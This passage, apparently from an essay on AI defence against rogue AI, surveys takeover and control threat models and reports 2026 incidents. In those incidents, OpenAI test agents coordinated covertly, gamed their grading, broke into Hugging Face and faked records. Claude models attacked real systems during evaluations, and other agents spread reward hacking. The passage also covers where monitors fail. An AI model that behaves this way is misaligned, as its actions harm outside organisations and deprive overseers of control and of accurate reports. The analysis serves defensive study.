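Other failures are possible even with loyal AI. People need food and clean air and a rogue AI doesn't, so it can threaten them with a plague but they can't threaten it with one. A clever enough persuader might change what people want. People disagree, while a thousand copies of one AI may all share a goal. People also spend much of what they have on living well now, while the rogue AI can invest everything. Christiano thinks this last difference would give the rogue AI only a one-time advantage.

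For a defender, the most worrying exception to the argument from symmetry may be a reckless attacker. Suppose the rogue AI with 1 percent of the resources can take a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of giving it the whole world and a 90 percent chance of destroying everything. If it cares only about its own share, it has reason to take the gamble, which raises its expected share from 1 percent to 10 percent. People gain nothing by copying it, because the same gamble would cut their expected share from 99 percent to 10 percent. The argument from symmetry works when one side's loss is the other's gain, but here both sides can lose.

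Defenders also need time to copy a rogue AI's strategy. If its best strategy is a surprise attack that leaves no one able to respond, defenders can match it only by striking first, which requires knowing that the rogue AI exists.

### Would anyone let the good AIs fight?

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop bad ones. He thinks that attacking is often easier than defending, that the good AIs may lack resources, and that people may not trust them enough to let them act. In some cases, the only real defense would be to prevent the bad AI from existing.

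Trust is a problem even for a defender with excellent AI. Suppose a hospital's AI traces an attack to a rented server in another country. The law forbids it to break in, so it reports the address and waits for a response. Meanwhile, the rogue AI has moved to another server, which it is also using without permission. A company could give its defensive AI more freedom, but it would then have less control over an AI it can't be sure is loyal.

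Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. That leaves only extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building such AI, building a massive defense system, or relying on friendly AIs that people can't correct. Few of the plans' supporters would welcome any of these, and an AI that nobody can correct would be a disaster if its builders were wrong to think it friendly.

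In a comment on an earlier version of the argument, Max Ra replies that an AI that lies and steals would face a very hostile environment. This is a good point about the early stages of a conflict, when a rogue AI has to hide, while a trusted one can openly rent a datacenter, call the police and ask a bank to freeze an account. That advantage depends on people being able to tell which AIs are trustworthy.

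The first rogue AIs might also be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might rebel with little chance of winning. For example, it might expect its developer to replace it within months, or it might overestimate its abilities. People could then learn from a failed attack before facing a serious one, as long as they noticed the failed attack and changed something afterward.

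A more pessimistic post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a danger that exists even if every AI obeys its owner. Someone could tell an AI to hide, build robots that build more robots, improve itself and return when it is strong enough to take over. Better network security wouldn't stop an AI working in its own underground factory. But the factory would need materials, machines and a lot of electricity, and someone might notice these long before the factory could supply itself. Robots can't yet run such a factory, so defenders probably have more time to prepare for this danger than for a rogue AI that runs on other people's computers.

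### Chasing a rogue AI

Superintelligence Strategy, by Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. The agent might raise money through cybercrime and rent computing power to run more copies of itself. Deterrence would do little against such an agent, because it has no government behind it and no single datacenter to sabotage, so the paper relies mainly on nonproliferation to prevent its release.

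In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers how to respond if prevention fails and an AI that has spread around the world threatens human survival or the US government. He looks only at measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and quickly, which excludes simpler steps such as cutting the power to one datacenter.

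Two of his options don't use AI. The United States could try to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, but nobody knows how well this would work, and other nuclear powers might think it was a first strike. It could also try to shut down the internet, but it probably couldn't do so completely. A shutdown would contain the rogue AI without removing it, and people would lose the network they needed to organize a response.

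The remaining option is to send AI after the rogue. One such tool would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue's copies and delete them. The hunter would have to be able to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer thinks it may not be possible to have both, because the limits that keep the hunter under control might also make it lose.

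He does give the hunter one important advantage, which is computing power. A rogue AI would have to gather it from machines it had broken into, while the hunter could have whole datacenters. That might make up for the hunter's restrictions, and it is the kind of head start in resources that Christiano's argument depends on. But if the hunter got out of control, people would have two rogue AIs to deal with.

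Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable solution, so preventing a crisis is extremely important, and that governments should agree on a response before one happens. Agreeing in advance would also help with the law, because a hunter would have to enter millions of privately owned machines in many countries. The FBI needs a warrant even to delete a known file from a few hundred American machines.

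### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody has had to fight an AI like the one in Vermeer's paper. In the most serious real case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which led to California's lawsuit.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to break into a target and bring back a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software.

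METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned tasks to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't earned them properly. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

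So an AI can go rogue without seeking power. OpenAI had trained the internal research model that did most of the work to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Those qualities are also useful in a defender. A hospital would want its AI to keep looking for an intruder after the obvious methods have failed, but without breaking into another hospital's systems in the process.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders traced an alert from a security tool to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the software service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in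 charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand what the message board meant.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise in its security data, and these models flagged the break-in. Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. This is probably the best evidence so far that a defender AI can help against a group of AI agents acting on their own.

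The defenders also had trouble using AI. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The attackers' models were running without the safeguards that blocked the defenders' requests. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

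Hugging Face closed the holes and rebuilt the affected machines, but it didn't know whose AI had attacked it when it announced the break-in on July 16. On July 20, after another alert the day before, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests and stopped them. Most of the attack was over by then, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12.

The days of uncertainty could have been dangerous in a more serious attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Under a deterrence plan, a government might blame a rival for something a company's test had caused by accident.

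The agents had also learned to fake parts of their own records. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small in scale. A company that relies on a defender AI's account of its own work should keep a separate record that the AI can't edit.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The news about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

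The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program on PyPI, the public library for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company.
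- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company, realized that the company was real, and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they read the evidence in ways that let them carry on and were reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Even the model that stopped on its own may have been lucky, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

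| Incident | Who noticed | What ended it | How AI helped the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI several days later | Many runs ended, Hugging Face removed the intruders, and OpenAI stopped the tests | It flagged the break-in and reconstructed the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | PyPI's automatic security systems noticed the package, and Anthropic later found the cause | PyPI removed the package after about an hour | It helped Anthropic search old transcripts |
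| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, in a later search | The runs ended before Anthropic knew | It helped with the search |
| Claude research model | Anthropic, in a later search | The model stopped its own attack | It helped with the search |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, about seven months later | The run ended before Anthropic knew | An AI-run search had missed this set of transcripts |

The two victims that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything. This is a problem for plans that rely on every institution to guard its own systems, especially since Anthropic says Claude got in using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. AI was much better at finding these incidents afterward than at stopping them. In a wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, more than any human team could have read, and found no further cases as serious.

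The first three incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, about 43 of every million runs would include a break-in. The rate for ordinary defensive work is probably much lower, because these tests told Claude to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in normal use. But a country that depends on defender AI might easily run millions of sessions a day, so even a very rare failure would happen regularly.

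Newer models do better, but not well enough for an operator to relax. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which AISI reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during an AISI test. This time, the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

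### Cheating that spreads

Defender AIs will often work in teams, such as hundreds of agents repairing flaws in the same software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how such a team can go wrong without an attacker. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. The problems included a faulty test that correct code failed, so the agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

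Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent of the agents that saw this also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. So a security company with an excellent reviewer could still have agents that learn to fake repairs. It would do better to hide rejected cheats from the other agents.

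Honest agents can help if they speak up early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Starting again with new agents also seems to work fairly well. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated on their next problem, but a new agent given only their written notes was not much more likely to cheat than usual.

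The results show that testing a defender AI by itself can make it look much safer than it will be in a team. But the tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show that a team of AI security guards would let an intruder in.

### When the defenders all run the same model

Buterin's worry about a backdoor in a model that everyone downloads applies equally when hospitals, banks and waterworks buy their defensive AI from the same few companies. Their systems could also share a blind spot for a certain kind of attack, or a tendency to refuse to help, like the refusals Hugging Face met during its emergency.

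An AI that monitors another AI can make the same mistake it does. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen did well. But some monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to the same conclusion that the internet was simulated.

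Using different models would make total failure less likely, but it could make partial failure more likely. Suppose every model has a 10 percent chance of containing a disastrous flaw. If all the hospitals in a country use the same model, there is a 10 percent chance that they all lose their defender at once. If they are split equally among three unrelated models, the chance that they all lose their defender falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least a third do rises to 27 percent.

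That is a good trade for hospitals, because the ones that still work can take patients from the others, but not for companies that screen DNA orders, since a terrorist needs only one company whose model has the flaw. These companies would be safer if each checked every order with several different models and refused it if any model flagged it, though this would also cause more false alarms.

Using several models helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of dangerous orders. If their mistakes are unrelated, three models together miss only 0.1 percent. But if half of the orders that fool one model fool all of them, two models together miss about 5.3 percent, and three miss about 5 percent.

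Models from different companies may well share mistakes, because the companies train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Still, they can behave very differently. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while the OpenAI models often copied cheats. A team that included both might get the early warning it needs. But Vaid also cites an experiment in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an operator can't assume that one company's models are always honest.

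Using a variety of models also costs money. A large bank can afford to test three models and keep one ready on its own machines, but a small waterworks may struggle to run even one.

The most independent second defense may be something other than an AI, such as a disconnected network cable. OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls, and Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A disconnected cable blocks access even if an AI is convinced that the internet is a simulation. Someone still has to keep checking it, because people can plug it in by mistake.

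An operator who wants two AI models to back each other up should test them on the same attacks. If each misses 100 of 1,000 simulated attacks and 10 of those are missed by both, the second model catches 90 of the attacks the first one misses. If 80 are missed by both, it catches only 20.
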